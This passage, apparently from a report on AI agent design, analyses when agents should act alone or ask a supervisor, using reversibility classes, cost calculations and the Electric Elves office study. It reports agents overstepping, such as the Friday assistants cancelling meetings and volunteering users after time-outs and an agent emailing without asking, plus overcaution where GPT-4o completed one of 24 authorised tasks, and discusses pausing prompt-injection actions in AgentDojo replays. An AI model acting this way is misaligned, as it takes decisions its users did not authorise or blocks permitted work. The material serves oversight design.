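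Khan found a related fault in LangGraph's approval gates. When several processes tried to resume from the same approval at once, the approved action usually ran once for each process. A supervisor who approved one €80 refund could in principle have triggered ten. Khan fixed this by making each process claim the approval in shared storage before acting, so that only one succeeded.

A lost reply can cause the same problem. If the connection drops just after the agent orders a transfer, the agent's records look the same whether or not the bank received the order. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts a blind retry, which can create a duplicate, with reconciliation, where the agent treats the outcome as unknown until the service provides evidence. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a unique number for each intended payment, and ignore a second order with the same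 number. The key has to be kept through the rewind, or the agent will create a new one and pay twice.

Sometimes the shop will instead want to undo the agent's changes but let it remember what went wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates reusable lessons from information that was true only of the abandoned attempt. After the supervisor removes a mistaken credit, the agent should remember that it misread the order number but stop believing that the customer has €80 to spend.

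Few designs include a way to undo an action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

### What undoing costs when the user changes the request

Zhai and colleagues use the distinction between memory and world to ask how much it costs an agent to change course partway through a task. They sort actions into four classes:

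- Idempotent (I) actions don't change the world, such as reading a file. (The word normally means that repeating an action makes no further difference, which is also true of some actions that do change the world.)
- Reversible (R) actions have an exact inverse. If the agent performs action a and then a⁻¹, the world is as it was.
- Compensable (K) actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
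- Irreversible (X) actions have no compensation, or none at a reasonable price. A settled payment is one example.

If a new request conflicts with something the agent has already done, an idempotent action needs no repair, and a reversible one needs only its inverse. A compensable action always involves some further work or loss, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the new request in full. Zhai and colleagues prove this, though it follows almost immediately from the definitions. A better model can't remove these consequences after the event, so designers have to either change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or postpone the irreversible steps.

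Their second result is a rule for how far back an agent should go. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the user's new request, keeps everything before it, and compensates and plans again from there. The total cost is the cost of compensation plus the work thrown away. Suppose an agent has researched venues, drafted a plan for an indoor dinner and emailed the proposal when its user asks for an outdoor barbecue. It should go back to the email, because going back further would waste good work and stopping later would leave the email uncorrected. The proof assumes that both costs rise the further back the agent goes, and that earlier drafts and searches don't restrict the new plan.

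The researchers tested the rule on three simulated office tasks, with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent and another instance of the same model as the judge. With the rule, the agent discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 when it restarted. Quality was about the same, at 3.07 out of 5 with the rule and 3.17 with restarting. Much of the reduction comes from the design of the test, because each task began with eight harmless steps and the user's new request always contradicted the first costly step.

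The evidence that the rule improves the result is weaker. DeepSeek-V3 scored 2.78 when it was told about the new request and allowed to continue. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 2.07 with the rule, 2.08 when it ignored the user's new request, and 2.48 with a full restart. An agent benefits from the steps it has kept only if it can plan well after the rollback.

### Five classes, R0 to R4

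Waghmare and Sufi's classes are meant to help designers decide in advance which actions an agent may take alone. Each class comes with a suggested policy. The shop examples here are illustrations:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example in the shop | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up an order | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Editing a private note that has a version history | Act, then notify |
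| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ordering a kettle that the supplier lets the shop cancel for €5 | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a courier firm's access to the delivery system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing anyone can do is enough | Sending a customer's address to a stranger | Never act alone |

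An action takes the class of its most serious effect. If the agent edits a private note and also emails it to a stranger, the action is R4. A tool that the software doesn't recognise is also R4 unless it comes with a trusted description. A designer can lower a file edit to R1 by having the software save a copy first, but the edit returns to its original class if the save fails. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

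The kettle refund shows how much depends on the circumstances. Store credit might be R1 while the customer hasn't noticed it and R2 once they have made plans to use it. The bank transfer is R4 if the shop has no realistic way to recover the money, but a shop that expects the customer to return the money might argue for R3.

Experts can also disagree about how to classify an ordinary email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class the intended delivery of content to an outsider as R4. A correction helps if the email gave the wrong delivery date, but not if it revealed a password. R4, the stricter label, is the safer default, though the supervisor would then have to approve many harmless messages.

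Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. More than half of the 203 tools that can change something were R4. This is a count of tools, so it doesn't show what share of agents' actions are irreversible. The labels are also drafts, which the researchers produced with AI assistance.

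Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His rating matched the draft label for 75, was higher for 67 and lower for 6. For most of the tools he approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so this wasn't an independent check. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate of about 50% doesn't estimate the accuracy of the whole list. It still suggests that the classes are hard to apply consistently. He kept one of the 31 R1 labels and moved the other 30 to a higher class, partly because he made different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change. These labels matter because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first.

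The draft list labels the commit tool R1 without conditions, but in the Git test the documented undo didn't restore a pending merge. The label needs to include the conditions under which it applies.

Tool makers already attach simpler hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes, the result didn't match their own label for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Some of those differences may be errors in their labels. But the hints can't express that an action is compensable, so they can't distinguish a purchase that the shop can cancel for €5 from one that it can't cancel at all.

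### Replaying recorded runs

To test how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi worked out where different rules would have paused the agent in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. About half the runs came from AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, and the rest from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

One simple rule required approval before any write action. The rule based on the classes also depended on what the agent had done earlier in the session. Once the agent had read data, any action that could send data out counted as R4 unless the destination was on an approved list.

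The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action. The class-based rule would have paused all 29 actions, and the simple rule would have paused 18. All 11 extra cases depend on counting a visit to a web page as a possible leak. This is reasonable because an agent can put private data in the address it requests, but if the class-based rule treated such visits as ordinary reading, it would also have paused only 18 actions.

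The class-based rule didn't reduce the number of approval requests. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule. Saving copies of private files beforehand would have removed only one request. A third rule, which asked only about high-severity actions, would have made 1,087 requests but paused only 9 of the 29 attack actions. On this evidence, the classes may help a designer put approval gates in better places, but they don't reduce the supervisor's work.

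A replay can't show what would have happened after a pause. The supervisor might have approved the malicious action, and a refused agent might have given up, asked a question or tried another route. The researchers counted every later request in the recording, even though an earlier refusal could have changed or prevented it. A person would therefore have had a chance to stop all 29 attack actions, but only a live trial could show how many they would have stopped.

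## When to ask first and when to act and correct later

The shop's supervisor can't review every refund, so someone has to decide which ones the agent should ask about and which it should issue at once and correct later if necessary. Asking takes up her time and makes the customer wait, but acting first risks a loss that nobody can reverse. Economists worked out part of this trade-off in the 1970s while studying the development of wild land.

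### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that its owner can either preserve or develop. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes their example as a redwood forest that could be kept open for recreation or logged. The owner can preserve the forest this year and still log it next year, but can't get it back after logging it. If the owner will learn more about the forest's worth in the meantime, preserving it has an extra value, called option value or quasi-option value, because the owner will be able to use that information. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

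Suppose the shop's agent is about to refund a customer by bank transfer, and the courier's report on the broken kettle will arrive tomorrow. Nine claims in ten are genuine. Paying a genuine claim is worth €10 to the shop in goodwill, and paying a false one costs €100, including the €80 and the staff time. Let v be the value of paying this claim, and count not paying as zero.

If the shop has to decide today, the expected value of paying is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −€1, so it does better to refuse and get zero. If it waits for the report, it can pay only when the claim is genuine, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = €9 on average. The option value is the difference:

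E[max(v, 0)] − max(E[v], 0) = 9 − 0 = €9.

The shop should wait if this is more than the wait cost. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) proves the general version for land and shows that option value is never negative, because someone who gets more information can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. In an experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), people made less irreversible choices when they expected to learn more before choosing again, much as Henry's result predicts.

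Waiting has no option value if the shop won't learn anything that could change its decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about environmental projects, and it applies equally to approval gates. If the supervisor sees only the agent's summary and has no better judgement than the agent, her approval mostly adds delay.

Sometimes the shop can learn only by acting. It may not find out whether customers abuse instant refunds until it has paid some. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the case for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces the information. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms, where the possible loss is much larger than a few refunds.

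### Comparing approval with undoing

Asking the supervisor is like waiting for the courier's report, except that she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that asking her costs €2 per refund in time and delay, and that she stops 90% of wrong refunds and never blocks a right one. If the agent uses store credit, the shop can instead let it act alone and take back the wrong credits that staff notice in time. Suppose they notice 80% of them in time, and that taking each one back costs €5.

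| Policy | Calculation, in euros per refund | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act, with no correction | 9 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |
| Act, then undo 80% of errors | 9 − 0.1 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100) | 6.6 |
| Ask first | 9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 − 2 | 6 |

Acting first and correcting later is slightly better here, but only because staff catch so many errors. If they catch a share c of errors, this policy is worth −1 + 9.5c, which exceeds 6 only when c is above about 74%. A shop that checks its credits only once a month probably won't catch that many in time.

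The threshold depends on how often the agent is right. Let p be that probability, L the loss from a wrong action, U the cost of undoing it, A the cost of asking and q the share of errors that asking stops. Acting and undoing is better when

c > (qL − A/(1 − p)) / (L − U).

If the agent is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls to about 53%. At 98%, asking costs more than it saves even if no mistake can be undone, because the shop pays €2 per refund to prevent an average loss of €1.80. If a mistake could lose the shop €1,000 instead of €100, asking would again be well worth €2. The shop therefore needs separate estimates for small and large refunds.

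The comparison also assumes that nobody corrects a credit once the supervisor has approved it. If staff catch 80% of those errors too, asking first is worth €6.76, slightly more than acting first. But an error she has already missed may be unusually hard to spot, so the true figure is probably between €6 and €6.76.

The assumption that she never blocks a correct refund is optimistic. If she blocks one in ten, the value of asking falls from €6 to €5.10. Agents can also obstruct legitimate work by asking again after someone has agreed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave agents 24 tasks that the user had explicitly authorised. With no safety instruction, GPT-4o completed 19. With an instruction to avoid guessing and to make sure the user wanted to proceed with sensitive operations, it completed one. GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models completed more tasks with that instruction than without it,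 so a shop would have to test its own agent.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a robot that has failed at a task and has to choose a repair. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a correct repair, 10 to a wrong one and 3 to a question, and allows for unhelpful and wrong answers. The robot should ask if its diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time. If the penalty for a question is 1, that threshold rises to 82%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask. The threshold applies to the robot's own accuracy, even if a better diagnostic program exists. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that may also find the answer by searching, and calculates how many failed searches an agent should accept before it interrupts someone.

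### Objections to asking only about irreversible actions

These calculations need numbers that many organizations don't have. A simpler rule is to automate whatever is reversible and ask about the rest. In the version given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general textbook, the agent should pass a decision to a person if the action is irreversible, its chance of success is below a set threshold, or its cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) turns the rule into a sliding scale, with more evidence and independent review for actions that are harder to repair.

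A reversible action can still do serious harm before anyone reverses it. If the agent wrongly locks a café owner's trade account on Friday evening, the supervisor can unlock it on Monday with one click, but the café will have gone the weekend without supplies. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and say their classes, R0 to R4, don't replace limits based on severity. Even a small amount of harm can make asking first the better policy. In the store-credit example, it does so when each wrong credit causes more than €7.50 of damage before staff undo it. A shop can deal with this by setting a separate limit on the harm an action could do before it is reversed, and having the agent ask first about anything above that limit.

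Waiting can be irrevocable too. Suppose a customer needs a replacement kettle for a wedding on Saturday and the last courier leaves at five. If the supervisor sees the request at six, it's too late to approve it. Sunstein describes the same problem in climate policy, where countries can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions but may not be able to reverse the warming either. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that delay often gradually reduces an action's benefits even without a deadline. So "ask if in doubt" isn't automatically the cautious choice, and the shop has to compare what it could lose by acting with what it could lose by waiting.

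A person can often make that comparison in advance. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, proposes a pre-authorised "envelope" of actions that an agent may take immediately, within limits set by an accountable person. For example, an agent could isolate a computer that is leaking data, and staff would review the decision afterwards. The agent can't take actions outside the envelope, even urgent ones. The kettle shop could let its agent send replacements worth up to €100 to customers with deadlines without asking first.

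A third difficulty is that small reversible steps can add up to a lasting change. The supervisor can remove one mistaken €5 credit, but 400 of them would total €2,000, and many customers would already have spent theirs. Steps that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. An agent might export a customer list to a shared folder and later make the folder public. The shop can reverse both steps, but strangers may already have copied the list. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that an early irreversible step can limit how all later steps can be corrected.

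The best reply is to limit totals and sequences as well as single actions. The shop could cap credits at €500 a day and have the agent ask before exceeding that. It could also make the agent's permission to share a folder depend on the folder's contents. This is more work than labelling each tool once, and a designer probably won't foresee every harmful combination.

The last objection is that nearly every action leaves some trace, so a strict reading of "irreversible" would require the agent to ask about everything. Sunstein points out that any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, since nobody can get back an afternoon spent playing tennis. He replies that the size of the loss matters, and that losing a wisdom tooth, though permanent, doesn't justify special precautions.

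*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) applies the same idea to the cost of undoing an action. Its strict test uses the worst-case cost, and its looser test uses the lowest cost at which recovery might succeed. An agent should involve a person if it can't guarantee recovery within an acceptable budget. A shopping agent could therefore add items to a cart freely but ask before placing an order that would be expensive to return. However, a budget helps little with losses that people don't measure in money. Sunstein argues that people who mourn an extinct species object to losing something unique, and the same could apply to the only copy of a family's photographs. A person may reasonably want an agent to ask before deleting those, regardless of the expected-value calculation.

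### Rules that weigh more than reversibility

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". His rule also considers how much harm a wrong action would do, how urgent it is, whether anything independent of the agent can check it, and whether an attacker could influence it. The rule sets the highest level of autonomy that each kind of action may have:

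| Highest level allowed | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone and people learn of it afterwards, if at all | Fast automatic undo, little possible harm, a reliable independent check and little exposure to attackers | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| The agent acts within an envelope, and a person can stop it | Easy to undo or to check, and too urgent for review; or only one condition from the row above is missing | Blocking a suspicious source for a limited time |
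| A person approves each action | Serious possible harm or hard to undo, with enough time for review | Adding generated code that handles logins |
| The agent only advises | No good independent check, combined with serious possible harm or exposure to attackers | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |

Under this rule, the shop's small store credits probably belong in the second row. They are cheap and easy to take back, and the software can check them against the order record, but a dishonest customer can send a faked photograph. The bank transfers belong in the third row. Changing the envelope always requires a person.

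Before using the rule, a shop would need to decide whether the envelope can include urgent, irreversible actions. Ghanem describes the envelope as a place for reversible actions, but the conditions in the second row also admit an urgent, irreversible action if something independent can check it. He leaves the thresholds for "serious" and "easy" to each organisation. He predicts that when there are many actions, auditing a sample of them within a well-designed envelope will catch more errors than asking people to approve every one, but he reports no experiment, so this is still a hypothesis.

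### What users want an agent to ask about

A rule based on expected losses may not match what users want. Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw (*Assistant or Actor?*, 2026). After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

The average was 4.65 for a task of moderate stakes, in which the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. The lowest of the five averages, 2.40, was for the task with the highest stakes, in which the agent identified the right version of an assignment and checked for missing materials. Trust was also lower for the email task, at 3.10 compared with 3.80 for the assignment task. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, although they knew it went to a test account and most thought the text was adequate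 or good. One student had told the agent to send it and still wanted a chance to review it first.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to confirm an agent's work more when it is both irreversible and visible to outsiders than when it is only high-stakes. But the two tasks also differ in that the email was an action that could affect a student's relationship with a professor, while the file check produced advice that the student could verify before submitting anything. The researchers labelled both tasks irreversible, yet in the file check the agent never took the irreversible step. The ratings may differ simply because people want to approve actions and see no need to approve advice.

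The students also all did the tasks in the same order, and they rated the email just after an agent had sent it without a preview. The researchers propose separating the causes by varying reversibility and outside visibility independently while keeping the stakes the same.

Some students were uneasy even about an action that was easy to undo. In the scheduling task, 8 of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder without mentioning it. They could have deleted the file in seconds, so a short notice would probably have been enough.

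## Deciding who decides, and when to take control back

An agent that asks its supervisor a question also has to decide how long to wait for an answer. The supervisor may be in a meeting or may never see the message, and a customer may be waiting too. Researchers in the 1990s mostly worked on whether an agent should ask at all. Unanswered questions became an obvious problem when a group in California started using agents in its own office.

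### A rule that decides once

The simplest rule is to hand a decision to the person whenever that has a higher expected value than letting the agent decide. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, trace it to Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper from Microsoft Research on when a computer should interrupt its user with news of an email. An alert is valuable if the message loses value with delay and the user wouldn't otherwise look soon. Its cost depends on what she is doing, which the software estimates from her calendar, her typing and the sound in her office:

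net value = (loss per minute of delay) × (expected minutes until she would look anyway) − (average cost of interrupting her).

If a message loses €0.50 of value per minute and the user would next check her mail in 20 minutes, alerting her now is worth €10. An interruption costs €4 if she is writing and €1 if she is browsing. With a 70% chance that she is writing and a 30% chance that she is browsing, the average cost is €3.10, which is less than €10, so the computer should interrupt her.

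Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied similar reasoning to an assistant called LookOut, which read the user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. It estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help. If wanted help brings a benefit b and unwanted help does harm h, acting is better than doing nothing when

p > h / (h + b).

If unwanted help does three times as much harm as wanted help does good, the assistant should act only when p, the probability that the user wants help, is above 75%. When p was lower, LookOut could ask the user first. If the user didn't answer, it waited for a time that depended on p, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

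Scerri and colleagues object that LookOut doesn't address the possibility that the user won't answer in time. LookOut does respond when the user doesn't answer, but only by giving up. That is good enough for a calendar entry, which the user can still add herself, but not for a decision that other people are waiting for.

### What went wrong in the Electric Elves office

Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, gave each researcher a personal assistant agent named Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Before a meeting, it had to work out whether its user would arrive on time and, if not, whether to delay the meeting, cancel it or let the others start.

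The first version of Friday learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation, then asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, one for choosing an action and one for choosing whether to ask.

At first, when Friday asked a question, it waited indefinitely for the answer. Colleagues sat in the meeting room while it waited for a user who never replied. The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday acted on its own. This helped, but when the system ran around the clock, it made some serious mistakes:

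- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

The time-out had replaced one rigid rule with another. Five minutes is a reasonable limit if the agent's choice is nearly as good as the user's, but a poor one if the agent might cancel wrongly. Friday was correctly applying a learned rule when it made the 50 delays. The rule counted each short delay as a minor nuisance but didn't account for the nuisance of all of them together.

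According to the project's retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), the researchers set out to study how software agents coordinate with one another. They hadn't expected adjustable autonomy to be a major part of the project, but it emerged as a problem during the work, as did privacy and office manners.

### Strategies with more than one step

Scerri and colleagues' solution was to plan a whole sequence in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. It sets out who gets the decision first, how long they have, and what happens if they don't make it. To compare strategies, they use four quantities:

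- **Decision quality** is the expected value of a decision made by the human (Q_H) or the agent (Q_A). It takes into account both how often they are right and what their mistakes cost.
- **Response probability** describes when the person is likely to reply. Let f(t) be the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(t) the probability that no reply has come by then.
- **Wait cost** is written W(t) for a decision still open at time t. It never falls, and it stops growing at some deadline.
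- **Buying time**, written D, means changing the plan so that waiting does less harm, for example by moving a meeting back. It has a price K and sets the wait-cost clock back by B minutes.

If the two decision qualities stay constant and the agent can decide instantly, three simple strategies have these expected values:

| Strategy | What happens | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent decides at once | Q_A − W(0) |
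| H | The human gets the decision, and the agent waits indefinitely | ∫₀^∞ f(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt |
| H(5)A | The human has five minutes, then the agent decides | ∫₀⁵ f(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(5) [Q_A − W(5)] |

The integral in the last formula covers the cases where the human replies within five minutes, and the other term covers the rest.

The strategy HDA adds a step. The human gets the decision, the agent buys time at moment Δ if she hasn't replied, and it takes the decision back at a later moment T if there is still no reply. Its expected utility is

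∫₀^Δ f(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + ∫_Δ^T f(t) [Q_H − C(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_A − C(T)],

where C(t) = W(Δ) + W(t − B) − W(Δ − B) + K.

C(t) is the total cost once the agent has obtained a delay. It is the sum of the wait cost up to Δ, the wait cost added since Δ, calculated as if it were B minutes earlier, and the cost of the delay itself. The delay doesn't remove the wait cost that has already accumulated.

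### How long to wait for the supervisor

Suppose a customer with a broken kettle is waiting in the shop's online chat. The supervisor's decision would be worth €10 on average, and the agent's €6. The supervisor's reply time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes. Waiting t minutes costs 0.02t² euros, which is €0.50 after five minutes and €8 after twenty. For simplicity, this cost has no upper limit.

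Acting alone is worth €6. Waiting indefinitely gets her better decision, but the average of t² for this distribution is 200, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.02 × 200 = €4, which also leaves €6. A rule that compares only these two options therefore gives no reason to prefer either.

Asking her, then letting the agent decide if she hasn't replied after ten minutes, does better than either simple option. She replies in time with probability 1 − e⁻¹, about 63%, and those cases contribute €6.00 to the expected value after waiting costs. In the other 37%, the agent's decision is worth €6 minus €2 for the wait, which contributes e⁻¹ × €4 ≈ €1.47. The total is about €7.47, almost a quarter more than either simple option gives.

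Ten minutes is also the best time to take control back. At any moment before she replies, the chance that she will do so in the next minute is about one in ten. Her reply would improve the decision by €4, so waiting another minute brings an expected benefit of about €0.40. The wait cost grows by 0.04t euros per minute, which reaches €0.40 when t is ten. In general, if replies arrive at a constant rate λ, the agent should take over when

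W′(T) = λ (Q_H − Q_A).

A five-minute limit would be worth €7.21 and a twenty-minute limit €7.08, so a moderate error in the timing reduces the value only slightly here. But the best limit varies considerably with the circumstances. If the supervisor takes 20 minutes to reply on average, the agent should give her only five minutes, because each extra minute is less likely to bring an answer. If the agent's own decision is worth only €1, it should give her 22.5 minutes. Using a five-minute limit in that case, which is roughly the mistake made on the early Fridays, would reduce the expected value from €6.42 to €4.18.

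Sometimes the agent shouldn't take the decision back. If waiting costs a steady €0.30 per minute and replies still arrive at a constant rate, another minute is always worth the cost, however long the agent has already waited. If waiting costs a steady €0.50 per minute, the agent should act alone from the start. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent should plan to take control back if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the two decisions. Taking control back is useful mainly when delays become more harmful as they get longer.

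The constant reply rate is the least realistic part of the example. A supervisor who hasn't answered after ten minutes may well have gone home, so her silence is evidence that she won't answer soon. An agent that took this into account would usually take over earlier.

### The value of buying time

After ten minutes without a reply from the supervisor, the shop's agent could instead apologise to the customer and offer a €1 voucher for waiting a little longer. The wait has already cost €2. Suppose the apology and voucher keep the cost of the next ten minutes to another €2, when it would otherwise have been higher. If the supervisor still hasn't replied after twenty minutes, the agent decides.

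This version of HDA is worth about €7.64, compared with €7.47 without the voucher. The voucher is worth offering if it costs the shop less than €1.47. The shop pays for it only in the 37% of cases where the supervisor hasn't replied within ten minutes.

At the twenty-minute mark, though, the agent faces the same calculation as at ten minutes. If another apology and voucher would work just as well, it should offer those too, and again ten minutes later. This is how a series of sensible delays can turn into 50. The mistake is to assume that every delay does the same harm, since a fourth apology annoys a customer more than the first. In a later version of Friday, the penalty for a delay took account of how often the agent had already moved the meeting, which effectively ruled out a fourth delay.

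Scerri and colleagues show that no fixed number of delays is always best, because for any number, some combination of harm from waiting, reply times and decision quality makes that number optimal. They also find that delaying is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. The extra time is wasted if the person is very unlikely to answer, and hardly needed if she is about to answer anyway.

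### Planning for a situation that changes

A written strategy like H(10)A assumes that the situation stays much the same while the agent waits. In the Electric Elves office, users moved around, and they took five minutes on average to answer Friday's questions at their workstation but about an hour on a handheld computer. The researchers therefore used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of choices under uncertainty. It requires a list of possible situations, called states, the actions available in each, and the probability and value of each result. An algorithm then finds the action with the highest expected value in each state, taking later choices into account.

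For each meeting, Friday's version had about 2,800 states. Each state recorded who had control of the decision, whether the user had replied, where the user was, how soon the meeting was and whether Friday had already moved it. In one group of meetings, the resulting plan was to ask the user first. If she left her office without answering, Friday might wait. If she still hadn't reached the meeting room later, it might delay the meeting by 15 minutes without asking again.

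The simple formulas predicted much of what these plans would do. Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected utility of each strategy for a user who stays in one place, and compared it with Friday's actual plan:

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | Friday's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | Delay twice, ask, delay, decide |
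| Small meeting, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | Delay twice, ask, decide |
| Large meeting, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | Delay twice, ask, decide |
| Large meeting, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | Delay twice, ask, decide |

Friday's plans closely matched the best strategy in each row, apart from delays at the start, which Friday used to reduce its uncertainty before asking. In the last row, asking was worth no more than acting alone, because a user who is away replies too slowly. The enormous losses in the H column come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. They show that waiting indefinitely is a bad policy under that assumption, but they are not estimates of the harm a late meeting does.

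Simpler code can sometimes replace a Markov decision process. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and had to decide when to stop waiting for bids or for the team leader's choice. Conditions hardly changed from one auction to the next, so the researchers tried replacing the full planning code with three lines that implemented HA. On logs from three auctions, the two versions closed the bidding at similar times: the planner left 14–29% of the available time, and the short version left 20–26%. A shop that gets the same kind of request every day might also do well with a simple time limit, if someone has calculated it for that kind of request.

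### Limits that users can set

The plan depends on accurate estimates, and users sometimes know things about themselves that the designer doesn't. So Scerri and colleagues let users add safety constraints. A user could forbid a particular state, such as any meeting moved to noon, or a particular action, such as the agent, Friday, deciding without her in the last five minutes before a meeting. She could also require Friday to reach a certain state or take a certain action at some point.

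Friday put these constraints ahead of expected value. The planning algorithm also ruled out any action that had a chance of leading to a forbidden state, and then did the same for earlier actions that could lead there. When constraints conflicted, prohibitions took priority over requirements, and the software could warn the user of the conflict. The researchers proved that the resulting plan never violates a prohibition if it starts from a state the algorithm has marked as safe. The proof holds only if the model includes everything that can follow from each action, so it doesn't cover events the designer left out.

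Constraints also made planning faster. The researchers applied ten constraints, pooled from all the users, to the meeting planner, which removed 1,180 of its 2,760 states and cut planning time by 28%. A great many strategies were still possible, and no single user was willing or able to write as many as ten constraints. It therefore seems unrealistic to ask people to specify an agent's behaviour completely through prohibitions, but a few well-chosen ones can rule out the mistakes they care about most.

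### Results from the office and from simulated cases

Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were moved or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without asking. The agents chose the presenter in five of the seven presentation auctions, and a person chose in the other two.

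None of the four earlier kinds of mistake happened again. Friday's remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is encouraging evidence from real work, but the researchers didn't run the old and new versions side by side, and the users belonged to the research group that built the system. Some users also started arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't treat them as late and delay the meeting.

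To find out whether longer strategies are useful outside this office, Scerri and colleagues generated random situations with 3 to 25 possible decision makers. In 70% of them, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When waiting did little harm, the agent's best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the most capable person and leave it with them. When waiting did a lot of harm, it was usually to give that person a brief chance to decide and then make the decision itself. Longer strategies were mostly useful when the harm was moderate. In every situation, the harm from waiting rose exponentially and reply rates stayed constant, so the 70% applies only to cases like these.

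The researchers also varied the penalty for moving a meeting and counted the states in which Friday would ask its user. It asked most at intermediate penalties, where the choice is close and the user's judgement is most needed. If the penalty is almost zero, Friday can move the meeting on its own because a mistake does little harm. If the penalty is very high, Friday can confidently leave the meeting where it is.

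The same pattern appeared when they varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but for a different reason. When that penalty was high, Friday acted alone to avoid the delay of asking, even though its own decision might be poor. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will ask more often when more is at stake. If the supervisor must see every expensive decision, the shop needs to set that as a constraint.

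Most of these plans changed little when the researchers slightly altered the costs they had chosen. In other ranges, small changes had large effects, especially changes to the value of holding a meeting without the user. How often Friday asked also dropped fairly suddenly as reply times grew longer. A shop with uncertain estimates should test nearby values before it relies on a plan.

### When the person and the agents disagree

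Scerri and colleagues assumed that a user's answer was always correct. This is reasonable when Friday asks someone whether they are coming to a meeting, but less so when a commander directs several fire engines and can't see what each crew sees. In earlier disaster simulations, human advice had sometimes made a team of agents perform worse.

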